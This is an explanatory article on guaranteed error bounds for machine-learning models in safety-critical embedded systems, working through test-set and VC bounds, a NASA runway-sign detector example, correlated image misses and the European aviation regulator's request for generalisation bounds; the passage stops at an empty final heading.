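# Guaranteed performance bounds for machine-learning models in embedded systems, and how they work with testing and independent safeguards

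## What a performance bound is and why embedded systems need one

A performance bound is a proven limit on a machine-learning model's error. It holds under stated assumptions and often at a stated confidence. Engineers most want such bounds for embedded models, which run inside a machine and may process a car's camera images, detect signals beside a railway track or steer a drone. These models take input from the machine's sensors and pass their output to something that moves, and usually no person has time to check the output before the machine acts on it.

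Machine learning builds a program from examples. An algorithm adjusts the parameters of a very flexible formula, millions of them in a large neural network, until the answers fit a set of labelled examples called the training data, so nobody has to write down a rule for recognising a pedestrian. In most embedded uses so far considered for certification, training stops before the machine enters service and the model no longer changes. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other firms, covers only this case, as a reasonable first step. Such a model still contains unintended errors, and the usual way to find out how many is to try it on some examples and count.

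### From a test score to a bound

*Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an article by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the example of a network that decides whether a camera image shows a construction sign, so that a car's motorway autopilot can switch itself off before roadworks. The network gets 480 images of construction signs and misses 10. If it also gets 520 images with no such sign and classifies them all correctly, it makes 10 errors in 1,000 images, which is 99% accuracy.

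The 99% is a fact about those 1,000 images. The car maker needs the generalisation error, which is the model's average error over all the inputs it will meet, weighted by how often each occurs. For a model f, an input X with true label Y, and a loss L that scores each mistake, Delseny and colleagues write it as

R(f) = E[ L(f(X), Y) ],

where the average E runs over the distribution from which images and labels come. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the probability that the network gets the next image wrong. Nobody can compute R, because nobody has the distribution. Engineers have n samples from it, and can compute only the average loss on those:

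R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ).

Measured on the training images, this average makes the model look better than it is, because the algorithm chose the parameters to fit those images. The generalisation gap is the generalisation error minus the training error. If the sign network is wrong on 0.2% of its training images and on 1% of all the images it will ever process, the gap is 0.8 percentage points. A network that had only memorised its training set could have no training error and a very large gap.

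Fresh images, which played no part in building the model, take away the flattery but leave the luck. A network with a true error of 1.7% would still make 10 mistakes or fewer in about one test out of twenty. So 10 errors in 1,000 do not entitle anyone to claim an error of 1%. They do support the claim that the error is at most 1.7%, at 95% confidence. This is a test-set bound, and its general form is

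R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here the tolerance ε is 0.7 percentage points and the failure allowance δ is 0.05. Making either smaller requires more test images. The failure allowance is the chance that the engineers happened to draw an unusually easy set of test images, not the chance that the car misses a sign. If they did draw such a set, the bound may be false, and they could not tell from the results.

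A bound can also come from the training data. Because the algorithm picked its parameters after seeing those data, a standard training-set bound has to hold for every possible setting of the parameters at once, which makes ε larger. Using one classical bound, Delseny and colleagues estimate that a network of complexity 100,000 (a measure of how many different patterns a model can fit) would need around 10¹⁵ examples to bring ε down to 10⁻⁵. They call the approach theoretically correct but practically intractable, but note that researchers were working on tighter bounds.

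The Fraunhofer IKS researchers make the broader complaint that single numbers create a false sense of safety. In the sign example, accuracy obscures the errors that matter because it also counts the 520 easy images. The network found 470 of the 480 actual construction signs, a share (the recall) of 98%. The researchers then treat recall as a probability distribution instead of a single value. Allowing only for the small number of images, they take the lower end of a 95% interval and get 96%. When they also allow for how well the network's stated confidence matches its results, they get about 95%. This figure does not yet account for the description of the environment or the quality of the data. The argument is sound, but the last step depends on a chosen set of rules for combining uncertain evidence, so the 95% is a sensible downward adjustment rather than a proven limit.

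### What the assumptions cover

The 1.7% bound assumes independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) examples, meaning that each test image is drawn separately and from the same source as the images the car will process in use. Either condition can fail. For example, a thousand consecutive video frames at 25 frames a second cover 40 seconds of driving and may show only one sign. A bound that treats those frames as a thousand separate draws is invalid.

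The "same source" half is harder to secure. Engineers start from the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as motorways, in daylight and at dusk, in dry weather. This description does not ordinarily specify how often each condition occurs, but the average error depends on those frequencies. Suppose 900 of the test images show daylight, with 4 errors, and 100 show dusk, with 6, and suppose these error rates are the true ones. If winter raises the share of dusk images from 10% to 40%, the overall error rises from 1% to about 2.7%. That is well above the bound, even though the network has not changed and the car has stayed within its design domain.

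Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system meets in use and those on which the engineers computed its bound. One cause is a change in the mix of ordinary and rare cases. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes two others: data that cover part of the design domain poorly, and data from simulations that differ from real conditions. Its medical example is an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans.

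A car could in principle check whether it is still inside its design domain, using satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to assess light and fog. But the committee points out that if this check relies on a learned model, it will also make errors.

The National Academies report briefly acknowledges in its opening chapter that statistical bounds on the loss exist, but says "they make assumptions that are violated in practice". That is hard to dispute for cars on open roads, but less obviously true of a machine whose operator controls where and when it runs. Much of a bound's value depends on which of these situations applies.

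### Three kinds of guarantee

The guarantee described so far limits the average error over the whole stream of inputs, but it does not limit the error on any particular image. Failures can cluster anywhere, including in the conditions where they do the most harm.

A different sort of guarantee covers every input in a defined set. For one photograph of a construction sign, an engineer can define the set of all images that differ from it by no more than two grey levels in any pixel, and then try to prove that the network gives the right answer on every one of them. Such a proof involves no sampling and no δ, and it holds regardless of how often each input occurs. However, small pixel changes are easy to define mathematically, while fog and half-hidden signs mostly are not. The proof also covers only images close to that one photograph, not those of the next sign along the road. The National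 Academies committee found that, at the end of 2024, researchers were still trying out the leading proof methods on small image collections, with networks "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models.

The remaining kind concerns how often a predicted set contains the true label. The network may return several labels, such as "construction sign or general warning sign", and the guarantee is that the true label is among them with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The usual method, conformal prediction, uses a further batch of labelled examples, separate from the training data, to determine how large the sets must be. The network needs no retraining, but the examples must resemble the inputs met in use, and the 99% is again an average. The size of the sets matters as much as the coverage rate, because a network that always returned every possible label would satisfy the guarantee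 but be useless.

Even together, these guarantees do not ensure safety. The sign network could satisfy all of them and still miss every construction sign at dusk, if the proofs covered only inputs close to daylight photographs and dusk scenes were rare enough in the data.

### Safety targets, and software without a failure rate

How small an error must be depends on the harm it could cause. Engineers express this as a safety target, the highest acceptable probability of a harmful failure per hour, flight, mile or use. Aviation has the most explicit scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines the classes of failure and the matching probability terms. The rates for the upper three classes below come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software. The rate for minor failures is the one the International Federation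 of Airworthiness gives for the European regulator's rules on vertical take-off aircraft.

| Class | Effect | Probability term | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or a little more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew may no longer cope; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
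| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ means one failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The FAA defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen in the total operating life of all aircraft of a type. The agency began attaching numbers to these words in 1982, to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. A low failure rate is not sufficient, because designers must also assume that any single element can fail on any flight, whatever its probability, and show that no such failure is catastrophic.

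A model's error rate and a safety target are also measured in different units. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that errs once in 1,000 obstacles. This amounts to 0.06 failures an hour in a city with one obstacle a minute, but 0.001 failures an hour in the countryside with one obstacle an hour.

Mechanical and electronic parts fit this scheme well, because manufacturers know how often they fail and analysts can combine the rates. Conventional software does not fit, because code does not wear out and a design mistake produces the same wrong result every time the same circumstances arise. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022) explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such mistakes. Aviation therefore relies on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code.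 The worse the consequences of a failure, the more of this work the developer must do. Under DO-178C, the aviation standard for software, the most critical level has 71 objectives, 33 of which require independence. Software whose failure would be major has 62 objectives, 8 of which require independence. The 10⁻⁹ figure still applies to the failure condition, but nobody calculates a probability for the code.

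Delseny and colleagues argue that this arrangement fails for machine learning because learned models are stochastic by nature, and that the specification should include an acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware. "Stochastic" is slightly imprecise, because a frozen network ordinarily returns the same answer to the same image, much as ordinary code does. The randomness comes from which images arrive and which ones the training data happened to include. The conclusion still holds, because engineers expect a learned model to make errors even after flawless development, which ought to leave none in conventional code, and they have no written rule for checking each answer.

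### Bound, test and safeguard

Machine-learning models fall far short of the reliability that safety targets require. The National Academies committee compares an accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a common expectation of 99.9999999% for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper and is measured per photograph, where most errors would hurt nobody, while aviation's 10⁻⁹ is a rate of harmful failures per hour. Still, 3% is thirty million times 10⁻⁹, and neither newer models nor a change of units would close a gap that large. The committee concludes that existing learning methods cannot close it alone, and that engineers must design systems that reach the target even though the learned component does not. Practical certification schemes for such systems are still scarce, according to *Safe and Certifiable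 AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper involving the Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the model's uncertainty with the acceptable risk. If the uncertainty is far below that risk, ordinary engineering mistakes are the main concern and the existing standards are enough. If the two are of similar size, the model may act directly, but its errors and the engineering mistakes must together stay within the limit. If the uncertainty is far above the acceptable risk, more careful development will not help, and the system needs protection that is independent of the model. On the committee's figures, a camera-based model with a catastrophic failure mode belongs in this last group.

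That suggests different roles for the bound and for testing. In the motorway car, the bound limits how often the network errs, as long as the assumptions hold. Testers look for failures that an average conceals, such as those at dusk, in rain or when a sign is half hidden behind a lorry. They also check whether the images used to derive the bound resemble what the cars meet on the road. The National Academies committee wants a separate team to do this testing scenario by scenario, with its own data. It also concedes that some assumptions cannot be checked before deployment, above all those about how well a system will recognise things it has never seen.

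An independent safeguard limits the harm when the network is wrong. For example, a radar-based braking system brakes for a barrier even if the camera missed the sign. A runtime monitor, which raises an alarm when the network's output looks untrustworthy, can trigger such a safeguard but does not replace it. A safeguard that uses the same camera as the network is not independent, because both fail in the same fog, so engineers cannot simply multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

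## A runway-sign detector: from a safety target to a required error rate

For hardware, safety engineers combine the failure rates of the parts and check that the resulting hazard rate is below the safety target. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, a short vision paper, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed doing the same with a learned classifier. They explain the reasoning but don't give a worked example.

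A learned classifier will always make some errors, and a deep network's internals are too opaque to verify directly, but engineers can measure its errors and calculate a performance bound. If they know how a wrong answer leads to a hazard, they can use that bound to calculate a limit on the hazard rate and compare it with the safety target, which Kaindl and Kramer call the tolerable hazard rate.

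Engineers train the model, measure its errors and calculate the bound. If the bound is too large, they add training data and start again. Kaindl and Kramer want the new data to include difficult borderline cases. They admit that this makes the statistics "heuristic", because hand-picked cases change the mix of examples, and that the training-set bounds available for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. Such a bound could help engineers choose between two models, but it could not provide a believable number for a hazard analysis.

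A test-set bound is much tighter. Ganesh Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, used one in a worked example, which the vision paper lacked. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts from a safety target for an aircraft and derives a miss rate for a neural network and a number of test images.

### From the safety target to a single image

A neural network uses a forward-facing camera on a taxiing aircraft to look for No Entry signs, which mark the parts of an airport that aircraft must not enter. When the system has confirmed a sign, it warns the crew. Pai adapted the system from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), but left out the automatic braking function.

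Pilots should see the signs themselves, and the warning is a backup for a distracted crew. Its failure therefore counts as minor, and the aviation scale allows 10⁻³ such failures per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures can combine to cause a hazard, is used to divide this allowance among the parts of the system. The network's share is 4×10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai assumes that an average flight passes two No Entry signs and halves the figure to 2×10⁻⁴, or one miss in 5,000. He states this target per taxi operation, but halving the figure makes it a limit per sign.

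The network processes several images of each sign. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, about 15 metres a second, the aircraft covers some 46 metres during the 3 seconds a pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking hard. By this rough arithmetic, about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, remain for detection. The design provides for 12 images in that time. Software then counts the network's detections and confirms the sign if there are at least 6, which need not be consecutive. The system therefore misses a sign when the network fails on 7 or more images.

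Pai treats each image as a separate toss of a biased coin, with probability p of a miss. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of missing the sign is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ (12 choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12.

Here "12 choose i" is the number of ways to pick which i of the 12 images fail. For i = 7 there are 792 ways. At p = 0.1, each has probability 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, so the probability of exactly seven misses is 4.7×10⁻⁵. Eight misses add 0.3×10⁻⁵, and the remaining terms add almost nothing. The total is about 5×10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is four times better than the target.

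The sum reaches the target of 2×10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000, when p is about 0.124. Pai makes this the limit on the network's generalisation error, which here means its average miss rate over all images that contain a No Entry sign. For the test he specifies a stricter rate of 0.1, so a network that misses the sign in one image in ten would be good enough for the system.

The threshold of 6 is a design choice. With a lower threshold the system would miss fewer signs, but a few stray detections could set off a false warning. Pai does not calculate false warnings, because he assumes in his example that a sign is always present and that nothing else resembles it. He acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues had used a different approximation and settled on 5 detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19. By the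 binomial sum, that combination would miss 4×10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the target Pai uses.

### How many test images

The true miss rate must stay below 0.124, and the measured one must not exceed 0.1. The difference of 0.024 is the margin for a test that happened to be easy. Pai uses half of it as the tolerance, so ε = 0.012, and sets the failure allowance δ at 0.001. He then applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For a fixed model f and n independent test images,

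P( |R(f) − R̂(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²),

where R(f) is the true miss rate and R̂(f) the measured one. The probability of a misleading test shrinks exponentially as n grows. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With Pai's values, ln(2,000) is 7.6009 and 2 × 0.012² is 0.000288. Dividing the first by the second gives just over 26,392, so the test needs 26,393 independent images, each showing a No Entry sign.

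This number depends far more on the tolerance than on the failure allowance, δ. If Pai had used the whole margin of 0.024 as the tolerance, about 6,600 images would have been enough. Making δ a thousand times smaller, or one in a million, would less than double the requirement, to about 50,400.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more images than the problem needs because it holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including the hardest case, a model that is wrong half the time. The measured error rate varies less for a detector that misses a tenth of its images. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) gives the standard deviation of a measured error rate as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.0018 for p = 0.1 and 26,393 images. Pai's tolerance is more than six standard deviations, while 99.9% confidence requires only a little over three.

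An exact binomial bound takes advantage of this. If a test finds k misses in n images, the upper bound is the highest true miss rate at which the probability of k or fewer misses is at least δ. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) compares the two methods on a weather forecaster that made 38 errors in 100 predictions. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate between 26% and 50%, and the exact calculation puts it between 30% and 47%. The exact method's advantage grows as the error rate approaches the near-zero values that safety engineers want.

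For the sign detector, the exact method needs far fewer test images than Hoeffding's formula. If the network misses 10% of the test images, about 7,300 images are enough to show that the true miss rate is no higher than 11.2%. This count assumes that the 0.001 chance of error is split between the two directions, as in Hoeffding's formula. If only the upper limit matters, about 6,500 images are enough.

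| Method, for a measured miss rate of 10% and a tolerance of 0.012 | Independent images needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, both directions | 26,393 |
| Exact binomial, both directions | about 7,300 |
| Exact binomial, upper limit only | about 6,500 |

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, also found that the exact method needs fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality. They call the word "exact" slightly misleading because the real confidence is often higher than the stated one, which errs on the safe side. Pai describes 26,393 as pessimistic and suggests approximating the binomial with a normal distribution, but there is little reason to do so, since a computer can calculate the exact sum immediately.

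### A model fixed in advance

Both methods require the engineers to choose the model before they see the test images. Each test image is then a fresh draw that the network misses with probability R(f), and the fraction it misses over many images is close to R(f). This no longer holds if the engineers used the images to choose the model.

To see why, suppose someone tosses a thousand fair coins ten times each. For a coin chosen in advance, the probability of ten heads is about one in a thousand. The probability that at least one coin lands heads all ten times is about 62%. Someone who picks that coin afterwards and applies Hoeffding's inequality to its ten tosses will conclude that it is heavily biased. A training algorithm also chooses a network after seeing the results, and from a far larger collection of possibilities.

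So the inequality does not apply unchanged to training data, and Pai is wrong to suggest that his formula can also give the required training-set size. A network that had memorised 26,393 training images could fail on half of all new images, even though the formula would give an error rate of at most 1.2%.

Repeated testing causes a milder version of the same problem. In Kaindl and Kramer's loop, engineers who keep returning to the same test images will gradually choose a model that suits those images. If they use fresh images in every round, each bound stays valid, but the allowed probabilities of failure add up. After ten rounds at δ = 0.001, the probability that at least one result was misleading could be as high as 0.01.

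*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a system from the company Xwing that finds runways in camera images during landing. As a sensible precaution, a separate certification team keeps the test images, runs each new model on them and gives the developers only the results, though it may also describe in general terms where the model failed. This feedback helps the developers improve the model, but the next model then depends to some extent on the test set, so a strict bound would need images from new flights.

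### Why δ is not a failure rate

Pai chooses δ = 0.001 to be "proportional to the order of magnitude" of the safety target, but nothing in the mathematics connects the two numbers. The target allows the system to miss one sign in 5,000, whereas δ is the allowed probability that an unlucky test sample makes the bound false. If a thousand teams each tested a fixed model on their own 26,393 images, on average at most one team would get a measured miss rate more than 0.012 away from the true one. Langford makes the same point about the exact bound, which for most classifiers is false in almost exactly a fraction δ of tests.

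An engineer who entered δ in the fault tree as the probability of missing a sign would exceed the target, because 0.001 is five times 2×10⁻⁴. A misleading test also has different consequences from an occasional miss. It happens once, before the aircraft enters service, and every aircraft in the fleet then carries the same substandard network for years, so its effect does not average out over more flights.

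The distinction also matters in other industries. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) separates a perception component's failure probability from the uncertainty in its estimate, because there is rarely enough data to determine a reliable component's failure rate precisely.

### Images that fail together

The calculation from 0.1 per image to 5×10⁻⁵ per sign assumes that misses in the 12 images are independent. But the images all show the same sign and are taken within little more than a second, so a faded sign or low sun shining into the camera will affect all of them. Suppose the network either finds a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. A per-image miss rate of 0.1 then means that the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

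| Miss rate per image | Signs missed if images fail independently | Signs missed if all 12 fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9×10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
| 0.124 | 2×10⁻⁴ | 0.124 |

The top row implies that a camera network that fails on one image in fifty would miss fewer than one sign in a billion, which is a good reason to distrust the middle column.

The worst case is when misses always come in groups of exactly seven, just enough to defeat the rule. A miss rate of 0.1 would then lose 17% of signs, more than if the detector failed on all 12 images of a sign together. To guarantee the target for any pattern of errors, the per-image miss rate would have to be below about 0.00012, roughly a thousandth of 0.124.

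Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. Some misses last only one frame. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) concerns objects that a network misses in one frame but detects in the frames just before and after. A 6-out-of-12 rule easily tolerates such misses. Other misses last longer. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) studied software that uses a detector's output to follow vehicles over time. Such software usually assumes that misses are independent, but they argue that detections close together in time are highly correlated, because the same object in the same surroundings tends to produce the same error.

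In one of Motro and Ghosh's examples, a detector loses a car for three time steps and then finds it again. If the tracking software assumes that misses are independent and happen 5% of the time, it puts the probability that the car is still there at 11%. When Motro and Ghosh added a hidden state for whether an object is currently detectable, that probability rose to 87.5%. The change improved tracking on recorded traffic data with all three detectors they tried.

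Engineers knew about this problem in conventional software long before neural networks were common. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994), in *Modelling correlation among successive imputs in software dependability analyses*, point out that the inputs on which a program fails tend to be close together. A moving machine's inputs also change gradually, so once they enter such a region they may stay there for several steps. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues, in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, add that a controlled machine can usually tolerate a short burst of errors, so analysts should define failure over a series of runs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this in an example where the software loses track of a stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. Pai also rightly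 defines failure over a series, but then calculates its probability as if successive errors were independent.

He acknowledges that the images form a correlated time series, so the network's responses are not independent and the example does not meet the i.i.d. condition. In defence, he argues that the requirements satisfy the safety target because he derived them from it. He also argues that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, which makes his requirements a tolerable worst case. The defence fails because a network that is always wrong about one sign in ten, and always right about the rest, also lies within that range. It meets the per-image requirement of 0.1 but misses the safety target by a factor of 500.

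The other part is much stronger. Pai assumes independence only when writing the requirements. Engineers must still verify the finished system on realistic, correlated image sequences, against every requirement on the list, including the original limit of 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. A system whose errors cluster would fail that check. The safety argument therefore depends on the check of whole sequences, and the per-image figure is a design aid. Engineers can use it to reject a poor network with little effort, since one that misses a fifth of its images is unlikely to meet the target, but they can't use it to show that a network is good enough.

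The per-image test can also fail to detect clustered misses. Suppose the network never detects 1% of signs, perhaps because they are an older design. The system then misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the target. But those signs add at most one percentage point to the average miss rate, less than the tolerance of 1.2 points.

### Counting signs instead of images

Correlation also affects the count of 26,393, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent images. If engineers collect 12 images at each encounter with a sign, and the detector succeeds or fails on all 12 together, then 26,393 images contain only about 2,200 independent results. To get 26,393 independent results, engineers would have to take one image per encounter and vary the signs, airports and weather.

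Teams that work with landing images already allow for some of this. Durand and colleagues never split a landing between the training and test sets. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of a similar runway detector, puts each runway entirely in either the training or the validation set, because pictures of the same runway are too alike. These rules prevent near-copies of training images from inflating the model's measured performance, but they do not make the images within a test set independent of one another. The 3,488 real images in Durand and colleagues' test set come from only nine flights.

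The direct solution is to count each encounter with a sign as a single trial, so that dependence among its 12 images does not matter. Langford shows that if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n, with confidence 1 − δ. To show a rate of 2×10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, the system would have to confirm the sign in about 15,000 independent encounters without missing one. At Pai's 99.9% confidence, it would need about 34,500 encounters, or some 414,000 images. Repeated passes along the same taxiway in the same conditions would not count as independent encounters.

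Simulation can provide more encounters. Durand and colleagues set a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach for their runway detector. They then used an algorithm that varies the distance to the runway and the angle of descent to find conditions in which the detector fails. They estimated a failure probability of 5.8×10⁻³, 58 times the limit, but had stopped the search early, after 33 iterations, to illustrate what a developer should do with a bad result. The figure is an estimate, not a bound, and it depends on how closely the simulator resembles real flight and on how often the chosen distances and angles occur. They suggest, as one remedy, switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit. Farther out, the aircraft would have to rely on its other navigation systems.

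## The European aviation regulator's request for generalisation bounds

No regulation required Pai to calculate a bound for his sign detector. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft types in the EU, has come closest to requiring one. Objective LM-04 in its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." The applicant is the company seeking approval for a system. Level 1 systems assist a person, while Level 2 systems work alongside a person and can act automatically under that person's oversight.

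EASA asks applicants for generalisation bounds under LM-04, but it acknowledges in the explanatory text that the bounds classical theory provides for large models such as neural networks are often too large, unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

### Two projects with a start-up

EASA worked out its approach with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops autonomous flight control. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used as its example a landing aid in which a neural network finds the runway in camera images. When the report came out, EASA called it a first major step towards defining "learning assurance", the counterpart for learned models of the development assurance that aviation uses for ordinary software. Learning assurance is planned work to find and correct errors in the data and the training, and to show that the model performs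 well enough on inputs it has not seen.

The second project lasted until May 2021 and dealt with a camera system that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the reissued report on that project, describes the development process that came out of the first project. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification up the other. A learned model adds a second V, making a W. Engineers prepare data, train the model and check it, then convert it for the aircraft's computer and check it again.

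The second check matters for any bound because engineers often simplify a network to fit the onboard processor, and the bound applies only to the version they tested. Cima and colleagues therefore consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold once the model is on the aircraft. Under the 2024 guidance, applicants should repeat the test-set evaluation on the converted model. Cima and colleagues also call for a check during operation that inputs still fit the distribution identified in development, because no guarantee about unseen data holds if they don't.

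Under LM-04, the applicant states during planning, before training begins, that the generalisation gap will be smaller than ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. After training, objective LM-14 requires the applicant to verify that bound on the test data. A classical training-set bound can be stated before training because it depends only on the type of model, the number of training examples and δ, whereas a test-set bound needs a finished model.

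### The price of choosing among many models

Pai used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the size of his test set. The inequality applies to one model fixed in advance. For a tolerance of 0.01 and a 0.001 probability that the bound fails, it requires about 38,000 independent examples.

A training algorithm picks the best of M models on the same examples, so the engineers need confidence that none of the M results is badly wrong. They can get it from the union bound, a simple rule of probability: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Applied to Hoeffding's inequality, it gives

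P(at least one of M models is off by more than ε) ≤ M × 2e^(−2nε²).

The sum given by this rule can be higher than the true probability but never lower, however strongly the events depend on one another. For the thousand coins of the previous section, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times, the sum is 98%, while the true probability of at least one such run is 62%. The sum is too high because it double-counts cases in which two coins have such a run.

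Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ [ln M + ln(2/δ)] / (2ε²).

The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of M, so choosing among a moderate number of networks adds relatively little. A team that trains a thousand networks and compares them all on one test set needs about 72,500 images instead of 38,000. But a training algorithm chooses among all possible settings of the parameters. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, which raises the requirement to 111 billion examples.

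| What the algorithm may choose from | Examples needed for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| One model, fixed in advance | 38,000 |
| A thousand models | 72,500 |
| A million models | 107,000 |
| All settings of a million 8-bit parameters | 28 billion |
| All settings of a million 32-bit parameters | 111 billion |

### From counting models to the VC dimension

Counting stored networks is clumsy, because the count depends on the number format and a huge number of those networks behave identically. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better method, which is to count the different ways the models can label the examples. Two models that give every example the same label also have the same measured error, so they need to be counted only once.

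With two possible labels, n examples can be labelled in 2ⁿ ways. The VC dimension of a family of models, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of examples for which the family can produce every labelling. For example, a straight line can separate "yes" points from "no" points on a sheet of paper. Three points that form a triangle have eight labellings, and some line produces each of them. Any four points have at least one labelling that no line can produce. If the points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. Straight lines in the plane therefore have VC dimension 3.

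Once the number of examples n exceeds the VC dimension d, the number of labellings the models can produce stops doubling with each new example. It is at most (en/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. For straight lines in a plane, where d is 3, and 100 points, that limit is about 744,000, compared with about 10³⁰ conceivable labellings. The union bound can therefore be applied to a finite number of cases, even though there are infinitely many lines.

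The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second set of the same size, so it counts labellings of 2n examples. Taking the logarithm of that count gives an expression dominated by d ln(2n/d). This is the main term in the formula that EASA prints as an example under LM-04:

G < √( [ d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ) ] / n ).

Here G is the generalisation gap, d the VC dimension and n the number of training examples. Suppose d is one million, n is ten million and δ is 0.001. Then 2n/d is 20, and its natural logarithm is 2.996, so the first term in the bracket is about 2,996,000. The second term is 6.9. Dividing the sum by ten million gives 0.2996, and its square root is 0.55.

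Under this bound, a network that makes no errors on its ten million training examples could still be wrong on 55% of new ones, which is worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 between the error rates on training and new examples, the applicant would need about 124 billion examples, which would take some 3,900 years to collect at one per second. The failure allowance has almost no influence on the bound because it contributes only 6.9 to a sum of three million.

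The standard derivation gives a slightly worse result, 0.63 instead of 0.55, because it has an additional d inside the bracket. A VC dimension of one million is also modest. Many camera networks have tens of millions of parameters, and for common types of network the VC dimension can exceed the number of parameters.

Such a network could still perform well. The VC bound holds for every possible distribution of inputs and every member of the model family, including networks that have merely memorised their training data. Networks trained on real images usually do far better than that worst case. A gap of 0.55 suggests that the method gives no useful information about the network.

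### EASA's way out

EASA attributes its concession to the first Daedalean report, so the agency knew about the difficulty four years before it published the 2024 guidance. It does not rule out that applicants will one day use sharper bounds, and it mentions compression, which makes a model simpler and so reduces the penalty the bound adds for choosing it. The crudest form of compression, storing parameters in 8 bits instead of 32, cuts the requirement in the table above by three quarters, to 28 billion.

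In the meantime, EASA allows test-set bounds, which applicants obtain in the testing phase and which do not depend on the model's complexity. EASA notes that their drawback is the need for a large test set in addition to the training data. The test set must contain tens of thousands of independent examples, though this is about three million times fewer than the VC formula requires for the same gap.

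Deriving the bound from the test set fits badly with the order of the objectives, because LM-04 calls for a bound before training and the test comes afterwards. If an applicant then verifies the bound under LM-14 on the same test set, the verification adds nothing. Verifying a VC bound is hardly more useful, because almost any test result is compatible with a gap of 0.55.

A sensible applicant would fix the tolerance, the failure allowance and the number of test examples before training, and calculate the bound once the model is final. The guidance allows this, since another objective requires the applicant to specify the expected performance on the test data in advance. EASA also warns that if the team returns to the data or the training after a poor test result, the old test set may no longer be valid and may need to be replaced.

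### Data that match operation

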